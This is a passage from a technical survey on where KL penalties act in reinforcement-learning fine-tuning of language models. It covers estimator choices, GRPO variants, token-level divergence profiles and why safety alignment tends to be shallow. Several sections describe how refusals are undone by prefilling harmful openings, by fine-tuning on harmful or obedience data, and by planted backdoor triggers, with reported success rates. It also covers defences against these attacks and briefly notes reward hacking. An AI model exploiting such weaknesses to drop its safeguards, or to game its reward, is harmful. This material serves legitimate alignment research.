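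When the penalty is in the reward, the gradient lowers the probability of A. When the exact per-step KL is in the loss, the gradient affects only the second and third tokens. Suppose the model samples A followed by the likelier token twice, giving log-ratios of 0, 0.59 and 0.59. The reward placement penalizes each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, so the penalties are 1.18, 1.18 and 0.59. The second token's penalty includes the third token's 0.59, but in this example that part adds nothing to the gradient on average, because the third token diverges equally whichever second token the model picks.

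Without that pressure on the first token, the model samples A too often. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that a local loss gives the wrong gradient for the total penalty whenever later penalties depend on the current token.

### Three estimators and their gradients

Developers commonly choose among three estimates of the per-step divergence, all computed from the log-ratio of the sampled token:

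$$k_1=\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\delta^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\delta}-1+\delta$$

The table gives their values when the fine-tuned model chooses 90/10 and the reference model 50/50.

| Sampled token | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier token (90%) | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Other token (10%) | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the true KL, but $k_3$ is never negative. It is also usually less noisy when the two models are close, which helped make it the standard choice in GRPO. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that $k_3$ corresponds to a version of the KL for distributions that needn't sum to one.

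An estimate of the KL can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the model changes both the estimate for a given token and how often the model samples that token. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, while putting it in the reward captures only the second. The correct gradient generally needs both, but for $k_1$ the first effect averages to zero, so putting the estimate in the reward is enough.

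*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both placements, and Tang and Munos also analyze $k_2$ in the loss. Their formulas give the gradients below for the three-token example, before multiplying by $\beta$. The gradients are taken with respect to the log-odds of A at the first token and of the likelier token at later steps. A positive gradient means the penalty lowers those odds.

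| Penalty | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.18 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

When used as a loss term, $k_1$ adds noise but no penalty, while $k_2$ gives the correct local gradient even though its average is not the KL divergence. Squaring the log-ratio of the whole response, instead of each token's log-ratio separately, would also restore the missing effect on the first token.

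When $k_3$ is used in the loss, it gives the gradient of the reversed KL, with the reference model first, which changes how the penalty is distributed among tokens. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the fine-tuned model gives one of them 99%, the gradient toward the reference model is about 11 times as strong as that of the correct KL. If the fine-tuned model picks a token half the time that the reference model picks 1% of the time, the gradient is less than half as strong. So $k_3$ in the loss penalizes lost variety more and penalizes tokens that the reference model almost never produces less. The weaker penalty on rare tokens could matter for reward hacking, because a repeated phrase that exploits the reward model may be very unlikely under the reference model.

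Using $k_3$ in the reward can move the model further from the reference. The penalty is 2.39 when the model samples the rarer token and only 0.14 when it samples the likelier one, so training makes the rarer token even less likely. Using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss fixes this problem because the two gradients add up to the correct one.

### What the choice does in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four values of $\beta$. With $k_3$ in the reward, every run collapsed completely or partly. With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs became unstable, which is consistent with the term adding only noise. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

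Of those two, $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher (in relative terms) on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology than with $k_3$ in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. But the methods were compared at the same $\beta$ without matching their divergence. Lower values of $\beta$ improved both methods, so $k_1$ in the reward may have done better partly because it restrained the models less. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, no KL penalty worked best.

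When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, putting $k_3$ in the loss gave nearly the same reward at a given divergence as using the correct per-token gradient. Forward and reverse KL are almost equal when two models are close, so a run that changes the model only slightly may not reveal the difference between the two gradients.

The difference was large when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL. With $k_3$ in the loss, the KL barely fell. Using the correct local gradient reduced it, and including the effect on later tokens reduced it faster. This experiment had no reward to hack, but it suggests that the shortcuts do the most harm after a model has moved far from its reference.

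The correct gradient also has a drawback, because the penalty is noisier for earlier tokens. In a 1,000-token response, the first token's penalty sums 1,000 log-ratios, while the last token's includes only one. If the noise were independent and equally large at each token, the first token's penalty would be about 32 times as noisy as the last one's. Comparing each response's total with the average total of the other responses reduces this noise.

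### Why GRPO complicates the reward placement

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation causes problems when the KL penalty is part of the reward. Suppose every response to a prompt is correct. Without a penalty, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. If the developer subtracts the penalty before normalizing, the rewards differ only in their KL estimates. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the coefficient $\beta$, so even a tiny $\beta$ produces full-size advantages.

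Yao and colleagues found that GRPO collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they trained when the KL penalty was part of the reward. Shah and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by subtracting the average reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation.

The division also affects a penalty that is in the loss instead of the reward. Yao and colleagues show that when answers are simply right or wrong, the division multiplies the gradient of the success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.99$. The penalty isn't multiplied by this factor, so relative to the reward it is about a fifth as strong at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.5$.

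Their method, FRPO, normalizes the rewards first and then subtracts the KL charges for the current and later tokens:

$$\hat A_t=\frac{r-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}-\beta\sum_{s\ge t}\delta_s$$

They evaluated it with pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts solves a problem. The table shows their results averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No KL | KL in the loss | FRPO |
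|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

FRPO was clearly best on the largest model but not on the mid-sized one. It also replaces GRPO's usual $k_3$ estimator with $k_1$, so the results don't isolate the benefit of penalizing tokens for later divergence.

Zhang and colleagues point out another mismatch. GRPO samples responses from an older version of the model, so some tokens are more or less common in the data than they would be under the current model. GRPO corrects for this in the reward term but not in the KL term, where the correction would multiply each token's KL estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. FRPO's penalties are part of the advantage, so they receive the same correction as the reward.

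### Learning the log-ratio as a value

Brown and colleagues build the penalty into the quantity they train. Their method, KL-regularized Q-learning, predicts the value of choosing a token $a$ after a partial response $s$ as

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

This rearranges the optimal step rule. Training reduces the squared error between $Q$ and an estimate of future reward minus later KL penalties. The log-ratio comes from the language model, so correcting a value also corrects a token's probability. A token's log-ratio grows only if choosing that token raises the estimated value.

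Brown and colleagues prove that these updates match those of a modified PPO. In tests on summaries and dialogue with a one-billion-parameter model, the method matched PPO on the penalized reward, and a language model judge preferred its outputs. They don't report where the divergence fell within the responses.

### Discounting, length and tokenization

Discounting later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step weakens the final score relative to the early KL penalties, as it does in the diffusion method of Kang, Lee and colleagues. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a 500-token response, the implied penalty coefficient is about 150 times as high at the first token as at the last. Brown and colleagues use $\gamma=1$ for language models, which makes the token-level penalty equivalent to a single penalty on the whole response.

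PPO has another setting, $\lambda$, which determines how much it relies on sampled rewards and how much on its value network. With $\lambda=0.95$, a KL penalty 100 tokens later directly contributes only 0.6% of its size to the current token's advantage. The rest has to come from the value network. If its predictions are accurate, $\lambda$ doesn't change how the penalty is distributed across tokens, but if they are poor, early tokens can receive too little of the penalty for later divergence.

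Averaging the log-ratio over length can reduce the penalty for divergence in long answers. Suppose a 100-token and a 1,000-token response each have a total log-ratio of 5. Subtracting the sum from the reward penalizes both by $5\beta$. Subtracting the average penalizes the short one by $0.05\beta$ and the long one by $0.005\beta$. The model could then reduce its penalty by padding an answer with tokens to which it and the reference model assign similar probabilities.

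GRPO usually divides both the reward term and the KL term by the response's length. This doesn't change the balance between them at a given token, but it gives each token in a 100-token response ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. Shah and colleagues instead divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives every token equal weight.

Tokenization doesn't affect the exact total divergence if the models' distributions over text stay the same. Splitting a word into three tokens only divides its divergence into three parts. Tokenization does change the average per token, since text that takes twice as many tokens has half the average for the same total. It also changes the gradient when the penalty is in the loss. If the first two tokens in the three-token example were a single token, the local gradient would include the effect of choosing A on the second choice,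 which would restore half of the missing 0.18.

### Long reasoning and one-token decisions

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the KL penalty is distributed very unevenly in models that check their own work. They describe such a model as alternating between writing a passage of reasoning with an answer and picking a single token to either stop or try again.

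A passage of $L$ tokens contributes $L$ log-ratios to the penalty, and the decision contributes one. They conclude in a theorem that the immediate penalty on the passage is about $L$ times the penalty on the decision. For typical passages of 100 to 500 tokens, the penalty would strongly restrain how the model reasons while leaving it fairly free to learn when to retry. They call this unbalanced gradient attribution.

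The theorem assumes that the penalty is part of the reward, that each passage counts as one action, and that log-ratios have a similar size at every token. It also omits clipping, though Zhao and colleagues argue that clipping wouldn't remove the imbalance. The assumption of similar log-ratios is the most doubtful. Under the standard objective, the optimal model diverges from the reference model mainly at tokens that change the expected reward, so a decisive retry token could have a larger log-ratio than hundreds of routine tokens combined. Log-ratios can also be negative and partly cancel within a passage.

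The penalty coefficient is the same at every token, so a unit of divergence is penalized equally in the passage and in the decision. When the KL is part of the reward, the passage penalty also affects the decision, because retrying incurs the expected penalty on the next passage and stopping avoids it. The proof includes this expected penalty but counts only the decision's log-ratio as the decision's immediate penalty.

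The result of the published numerical example comes from counting the same tokens repeatedly. In the example, a model answers a multiplication problem incorrectly, retries and gets it right. Each answer has eight tokens, and the calculation multiplies the log-ratio of the whole answer by eight, even though by the chain rule that log-ratio already includes all eight tokens. The published gradients are 0.186 for the choice of answer and 0.079 for the decision to retry. Counting each log-ratio once changes them to about 0.003 and 0.021, so the decision to retry gets the larger gradient in this example.

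Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiplication. On products of three-digit and nine-digit numbers, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 34%, while a model trained to imitate worked solutions with corrections scored 0%. On hard problems, the reinforcement-learning model continued to reject many of its wrong answers, while the imitation model almost stopped doing so. These results support their view that reinforcement learning improves the decision to retry. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because they put the KL penalty in the loss and didn't compare runs with and without it.

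### Limiting drift without a KL term

Some recent recipes drop the penalty, so they don't have to choose where to apply it. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, a training method for reasoning models, whose developers argue that removing the KL penalty lets the model explore more and saves memory. Shah and colleagues also note that Prime-RL, an open-source training library, seems to have removed its KL loss.

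These recipes still rely on clipping to limit each update, but clipping allows more divergence when a token already has a moderate probability than when it is rare. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token can go from 50% to 60% or from 1% to 1.2% before clipping takes effect. The first change has a KL of 0.02 and the second 0.0002. The limit applies again from the new probability after every round of sampling, so ten rounds at the maximum would raise a 1% token to about 6%.

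Training on older samples can make a KL penalty useful again. When Shah and colleagues let the sampling model lag behind the trained one, training without a penalty became unstable in some settings, while $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss kept training stable. Zhang and colleagues keep a KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a newer version. This restrains the model between replacements but still allows it to move far from the original.

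## Where fine-tuned language models diverge, token by token

After training, researchers can measure how much fine-tuning changed a language model's predictions at each token, whatever penalty coefficient the developers used. In most of these measurements, the changes are large at a few tokens, often near the start of the response, and small elsewhere.

### Measuring a divergence profile

To measure a divergence profile, researchers give the fine-tuned model and the reference model the same prompt and the same partial response, then compare their probabilities for the next token. They repeat this at every position of many responses and average the results:

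$$\overline{D}_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The set $\mathcal D_t$ contains only responses with at least $t$ tokens. The average at token 500 therefore leaves out every response shorter than 500 tokens, so a late rise or fall in the profile may reflect only a change in which responses are averaged.

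Some researchers use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead. It averages the KL divergences of the two models from their midpoint $M=\tfrac12(\pi+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the order of the models doesn't matter, and it never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$. When there are only two possible tokens and the probability of one rises from 50% to 90%, the JS divergence is 0.10 and the KL is 0.37. If it rises from 0.01% to 99.99%, the JS divergence is 0.69 and the KL is 9.2. JS keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating an average, but it understates their share of the path divergence.

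The measured divergence also depends on where the preceding tokens came from. By the chain rule, only responses written by the fine-tuned model give its path divergence. Responses from another source show how the model would behave in situations it might rarely reach by itself. The source doesn't affect the first token's divergence, because only the prompt precedes it.

A profile by position can also hide the role of particular words. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of a token from the effect of its position. It compared a model's predictions with and without an extra passage of context, using 500 responses to harmful prompts. For each kind of token, it subtracted the average divergence at the positions where that token occurs. Without this correction, a word like "I" could seem important only because many responses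 begin with it.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) published the first influential profile in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. For both pairs of models, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

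The chat models' refusals nearly all began the same way. Llama's started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To see how much these openings matter, Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their responses with a refusal and let them write the rest. The table shows how often their responses were harmful.

| Base model | No fixed opening | "I cannot" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
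|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 8.7% | 1.0% |

A base model that has started to refuse usually keeps refusing, so safety training can make most responses safe by changing only how they begin.

Such safety is fragile because it depends on the model beginning with a refusal. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful responses rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Further training can also undo the refusals. Six updates on harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. In that experiment, the KL measured on the retrained model's own responses was again largest at the first tokens.

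They conclude that most of the KL divergence from safety training falls on the first few tokens. The profile on harmful answers alone can't establish this, because the chat models almost never write those answers. The experiment with fixed openings is better evidence. If the base model also refuses after "I apologize, but I cannot", the two models probably agree on the substance of what follows, though their wording could still differ.

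Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models are trained. People rarely write examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, and in reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal gets little feedback on other openings. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once given its opening, so training on those later tokens produces little gradient. The preference data may also contribute. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal separating preferred from rejected responses is often concentrated in the early tokens.

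As a remedy, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This increased the divergence at later tokens in harmful answers and often made the model harder to exploit. They also designed a training objective that limits how much later fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for the early tokens.

### Safety training that changes later tokens

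Standard preference training can change token probabilities well past the start of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe response became after training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average log-ratio was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a curriculum that trained in stages. A log-ratio of 3.3 means a token became about 27 times less likely. DPO probably affects these later tokens because it trains directly on rejected responses, whereas online reinforcement learning has to sample a response before it can learn from it. But making unsafe tokens less likely doesn't guarantee that the model will generate something safe instead.

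Other methods put the safety decision later in the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before committing to a decision. The KL from the untrained model was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. That token controls the reply's safety, since overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used four rewards, which covered whether the reasoning identified the risk, whether the text was free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and whether the answer was useful. The KL from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but remained low on general prompts.

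The rewards help explain this, since text anywhere in the response can raise or lower them. Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a single judgment of whether the response was safe. On a benchmark that checks the reasoning as well as the answer, this model and the one trained with the full method both gave safe answers about 99% of the time, but the reasoning passed in 27% of cases with the single judgment and 78% with the full method.

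The high KL doesn't prove that the model can recover from a harmful opening. Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of assessing the request, identifying the harm, justifying a refusal, refusing and suggesting something safer. Learning that pattern would change the wording of the whole response even if only a few tokens determined its safety. The trained model withstood 97% of attacks in one test, but those attacks altered the prompt rather than the start of the response.

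Much of the divergence can also fall on tokens with no clear connection to safety. *EOPSA* (2026) trains a student model to match a safer teacher and measures the KL between them. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of the tokens it considered and 48.3% of the KL. The rest of the KL was on function words and other stylistic differences. The method filters these tokens out because training on them harmed the model's reasoning.

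### Sparse changes under checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards leaves most tokens almost unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a looser upper clipping limit, and the other, SimpleRL, used GRPO. On the trained models' own answers to problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the JS divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of tokens for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

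The DAPO result shows that sparse changes don't require a KL penalty. On average, a policy gradient changes a token's probability only if the alternatives lead to different expected rewards, and most tokens in a solution have little effect on the reward. Supervised fine-tuning changes the probabilities at every token where the model's prediction differs from the example. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more tokens, throughout the response.

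Clipping affects how the changes are distributed across tokens. When a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was trained with DAPO, an upper clipping limit of 1.2 left more tokens with near-zero change than a limit of 1.28 did, but it made the largest changes larger.

However, not all reinforcement learning methods produce sparse changes. *Rebellious Student* (2026) used the same measure and found that GRPO stayed close to the base model at most tokens, while RLRT, a method designed to encourage exploration, changed far more of them.

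In the Qwen team's experiments, average divergence was highest near the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to choosing an approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses varied widely, and isolated peaks could appear anywhere. Numerals and operators mostly stayed the same, while reasoning words and common function words changed more often. Context mattered more than the word itself: "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences had low divergence.

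Most unchanged tokens also had low entropy: the model was already fairly certain of the next token. The variance approximation predicts this. If two possible tokens lead to different values and the reference model picks them 99% and 1% of the time, the variance and the optimal divergence under a weak tilt are both about 25 times smaller than if it picked each token half the time. SimpleRL's changes were concentrated at uncertain tokens, as predicted. DAPO also changed some tokens that the base model was confident about, but it has no KL penalty, so the approximation doesn't describe its optimum.

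The team swapped tokens between models to test whether the changed tokens matter. One model wrote the response, but the other chose the next token whenever the JS divergence exceeded a threshold. The table shows the results on AIME 2024. The counts exclude swaps where both models chose the same token.

| Trained version | Model writing most of the response | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
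|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 26% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | Under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, only 13 swaps per response raised the base model from 5% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%.

With enough swaps, the mixed model differs from the trained one only at low-divergence tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the small differences at more than 90% of tokens have little combined effect on accuracy, but not that every swapped token was important. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the improvement depended on many tokens rather than on one.

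The trained models' top-ranked tokens were mostly ones to which the base model already assigned high probability. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

### What a change at the first token can cost

A concentrated change can still damage other abilities. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B either on mathematics or on following checkable instructions, such as length limits. They measured the JS divergence on the base models' responses to both kinds of task. It was highest at the first token in all 12 combinations of model, training and benchmark. On AIME, the divergence at the first token was 9.8 to 106.7 times that in the interior of the response. These ratios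 depend partly on the use of the base models' responses, since later tokens follow text that the trained model might not have written.

Training on instructions made the models begin their responses to mathematics problems with a direct answer instead of step-by-step reasoning. The first token that became most likely after training had an average probability of only 1.9% in one base model and 0.4% in the other. The models' chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts fell with more training. Wei and colleagues found that controlling the opening of the response changed the models' success at mathematics, so the first tokens caused at least part of the decline.

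They also tested a uniform KL penalty when training a model on instructions after mathematics. With $\beta=0.12$, the model largely kept its mathematical ability but made the smallest gains in following instructions. Weaker penalties only delayed the loss of mathematical ability. They didn't test a penalty on the opening alone, although their profile suggests it would be worth trying. They ran each training setup only once.

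### Critical windows

Text and image generators often settle a feature of the output within a short interval, which Li, Karan and Chen (2025) call a critical window in *Blink of an eye*. Their theory of these windows covers both kinds of model. It is based on an experiment in which part of a finished output is erased, by cutting off the last tokens of a text or adding noise to an image, and the model generates that part again.

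Suppose the original is a story about a cat. If only the last sentence is missing, the new version will still be about a cat, but if almost everything is missing, it may be about a dog. The critical window is the part of generation where the outcome switches between these two cases.

To make this precise, take a narrow group of outputs, such as cat stories, within a broader one, such as animal stories. Li and colleagues compare distributions using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose that after erasing, partial outputs from the narrow and broad groups are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, while partial outputs from the broad group are still at least $1-\varepsilon^2$ from everything else. The regenerated outputs then match the broad group to within

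$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $W$ is the probability of an output outside the broad group divided by the probability of one inside it. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $W=1$, the error is at most 0.085. The proof combines two facts: the partial output no longer reveals whether the story was about a cat, but it still rules out stories that aren't about animals.

The window's width depends on how quickly the output reveals the feature. If safe responses always begin with a refusal and harmful ones never do, the window is just those first few tokens, as in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues model problem-solving as a random walk in which a strong solver steps forward with probability $0.5+\Delta$ and a weak one with probability $0.5-\Delta$. Telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ steps, so a small difference in skill creates a wide window.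 For a diffusion model that generates two well-separated Gaussian clusters, the width doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

Researchers looked for critical windows in the responses of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks. They cut each response at several points, regenerated the rest 100 times from each cut, and measured how often the final answer stayed the same. They counted a critical window wherever that rate jumped by more than 50 percentage points between neighboring cuts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 42% of Llama's responses had a critical window, compared with 30% of Phi-3's and 17% of Qwen's.

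Responses with a window were less accurate, by 41 percentage points for Llama on MATH. Windows may be more common on hard questions, so this gap doesn't show that they cause mistakes. The large jump in a window is possible only if the model was at least somewhat unsure of the answer beforehand, and models are less sure on hard questions.

A critical window determines where the optimal model diverges only if the feature settled in that window affects the reward. For example, if the window settles whether a story is about a cat or a dog, and the reward model scores both equally, the optimal model doesn't diverge there. By the variance approximation, if one token settles the reward, nearly all of the optimal model's divergence falls on that token. If 100 tokens settle it in equal parts, the divergence is spread evenly across them, and the total is the same for a weak tilt.

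### Is concentration a defect?

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) argues that shallow safety is optimal under the standard objective. The gradient at a token is the covariance between the expected harm after that token and the gradient of the token's log-probability. If the first $k$ tokens fully determine whether a response is harmful, later tokens have no effect on expected harm and receive no gradient. Young calls $k$ the harm horizon. The paper also proves that, under weak training pressure, the optimal KL at a token is at most proportional to the variance in expected harm that the token resolves, in line with the variance approximation.

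This explains why divergence should be concentrated on a model's own responses, but it doesn't fully explain the low divergence that Qi and colleagues measured on harmful answers. After some of the supplied openings, the chat models produced harmful responses only about half the time. Unless this was almost entirely because some requests led to harm and others didn't, later tokens could still prevent harm after the opening.

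The optimal model is much more likely than the reference model to recover from a compliant opening. Suppose the reference model turns back and refuses 1% of the time after such an opening. With a reward of 1 for a harmless response, 0 for a harmful one and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model multiplies the odds of turning back by about 22,000, so it refuses more than 99% of the time. The optimal step rule applies after every opening, however rare, so a model that can't recover from a compliant one falls short of the optimum.

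The training objective barely penalizes this shortfall. If the model begins with a compliant opening once in 10,000 responses and then behaves like the reference model, it loses only about 0.00005 in penalized reward. A sample of 100,000 responses would include about ten such openings from which the model could learn to recover. Standard training can therefore get very close to the best score without fixing the weakness.

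Young proposes an extra penalty for failing to recover from openings supplied by an adversary. In the simplest version of the solution, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a recovery token, such as "Sorry". Adding 5 raises a 1% chance of recovery to 60%. If the extra penalty shrinks by 5% per token, the chance at token 50 is only 1.5%. This calculation gives the KL penalty full weight after the supplied openings. The actual objective weights it by the probability that the model produces those openings on its own, so the optimal model would recover more often than the formula predicts.

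A per-token penalty coefficient could also help indirectly. If the coefficient were high on the first few tokens and low afterward, the model would still open its responses much as the reference model does, including by starting to comply with harmful requests. It would then have to correct itself to get a high reward, so training would include many examples of self-correction. The drawback is that the finished model would still begin many harmful answers before correcting itself.

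## Methods that set a different penalty for each token

Several methods vary the penalty coefficient from token to token. Some relax the penalty at the tokens that matter most, while others tighten it there.

### Holding the opening of a response in place

A company that lets customers fine-tune its chatbot wants the model to learn new tasks without losing its refusals. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that restrains those tokens most. The model learns to imitate example responses, without a reward:

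$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t\,\delta_t),\qquad \delta_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The reference model is the chatbot before customization. The coefficient $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

The gradient at each token is the ordinary imitation gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t\delta_t)$. This factor is 1 at the start of training, when the two models are identical. Once a token has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the factor is 0.85 with $\beta_t=0.1$ but only 0.005 with $\beta_t=2$. Training therefore soon stalls at the early tokens, where $\beta_t$ is larger, but continues at the later ones.

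The factor never turns negative, so this loss slows divergence but never pulls the model back. If every example continues a given opening with the same token, the loss is lowest when that token has a probability of 1, whatever the coefficient. Qi and colleagues prove that a very large coefficient keeps the model at the reference distribution, but the proof assumes that the data contain every possible next token after each partial response. A hundred harmful examples contain very few of these continuations. In practice, the protection depends on the gradients becoming too small to matter before training ends.

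They tested the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat with three attacks. One trained the model on 100 harmful answers, and another on examples of absolute obedience. The third planted a backdoor, so that the model would answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger phrase. The table shows how often the model gave harmful responses after each attack, and how well it learned grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) in a separate run.

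| Coefficient | Harmful answers | Obedience | Backdoor, with trigger | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 79.5% | 90.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 37.4% |
| 0.1 at every token | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 at every token | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| 2 at every token | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The constrained runs differ only in their coefficients, so comparing them isolates the effect of the schedule. The uneven schedule beats a uniform coefficient of 0.5 in every column. A uniform coefficient of 2 blocks the attacks but severely lowers the model's math score, which was 25.5% before fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't test the reverse schedule, with a strong constraint only on later tokens.

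Qi and colleagues also increase the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, because the constraint has no effect until the model has started to change. Two ordinary updates on harmful answers are enough to raise the harmful response rate from 1.5% to 22.4%. Without the learning-rate warm-up, the constrained model gave harmful responses 69.6% of the time after the obedience attack, instead of 8.1%.

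When the training data is harmless, the warm-up provides nearly all of the protection. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, raised the rate of harmful responses to 23.4%. The rate was 3.8% with only the warm-up and 3.2% with both the warm-up and the constraint. The likely reason is that the chatbot usually begins with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the Samsum examples begin with the summary itself, so the first few updates sharply change the model's predictions for the early tokens and weaken its refusals.

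### Penalizing only safety-related words

A refusal can come after the first five tokens. PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), selects tokens from the model's vocabulary instead of positions in the response. It picks the tokens whose average probability rose most from the base model to the chatbot, measured on the chatbot's own answers to harmful questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and the comma.

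PACT then penalizes changes only among these tokens. At each position, it multiplies the reference model's probability for each selected token by that token's average rise, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives a target distribution. The penalty is the KL divergence from this target to the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the same tokens. The coefficient is the same at every position, but the penalty doesn't apply to most of the vocabulary.

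The weights make PACT's target distribution different from the reference model's. If two selected tokens are equally likely under the reference model and have weights of 0.3 and 0.1, their target probabilities are 75% and 25%. PACT therefore penalizes even a model identical to the reference, pushing it towards the tokens whose probabilities safety training raised most.

The rescaling also removes the selected tokens' total probability. If the fine-tuned model's probabilities are rescaled too, the model could move most of its probability from "I" to "Sure" without penalty, as long as the proportions among the selected tokens stayed the same.

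The reference model can also be a poor guide on harmful training examples, because given a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, it may itself predict more harmful text. PACT addresses this by mixing in the predictions the reference model makes when the request is hidden.

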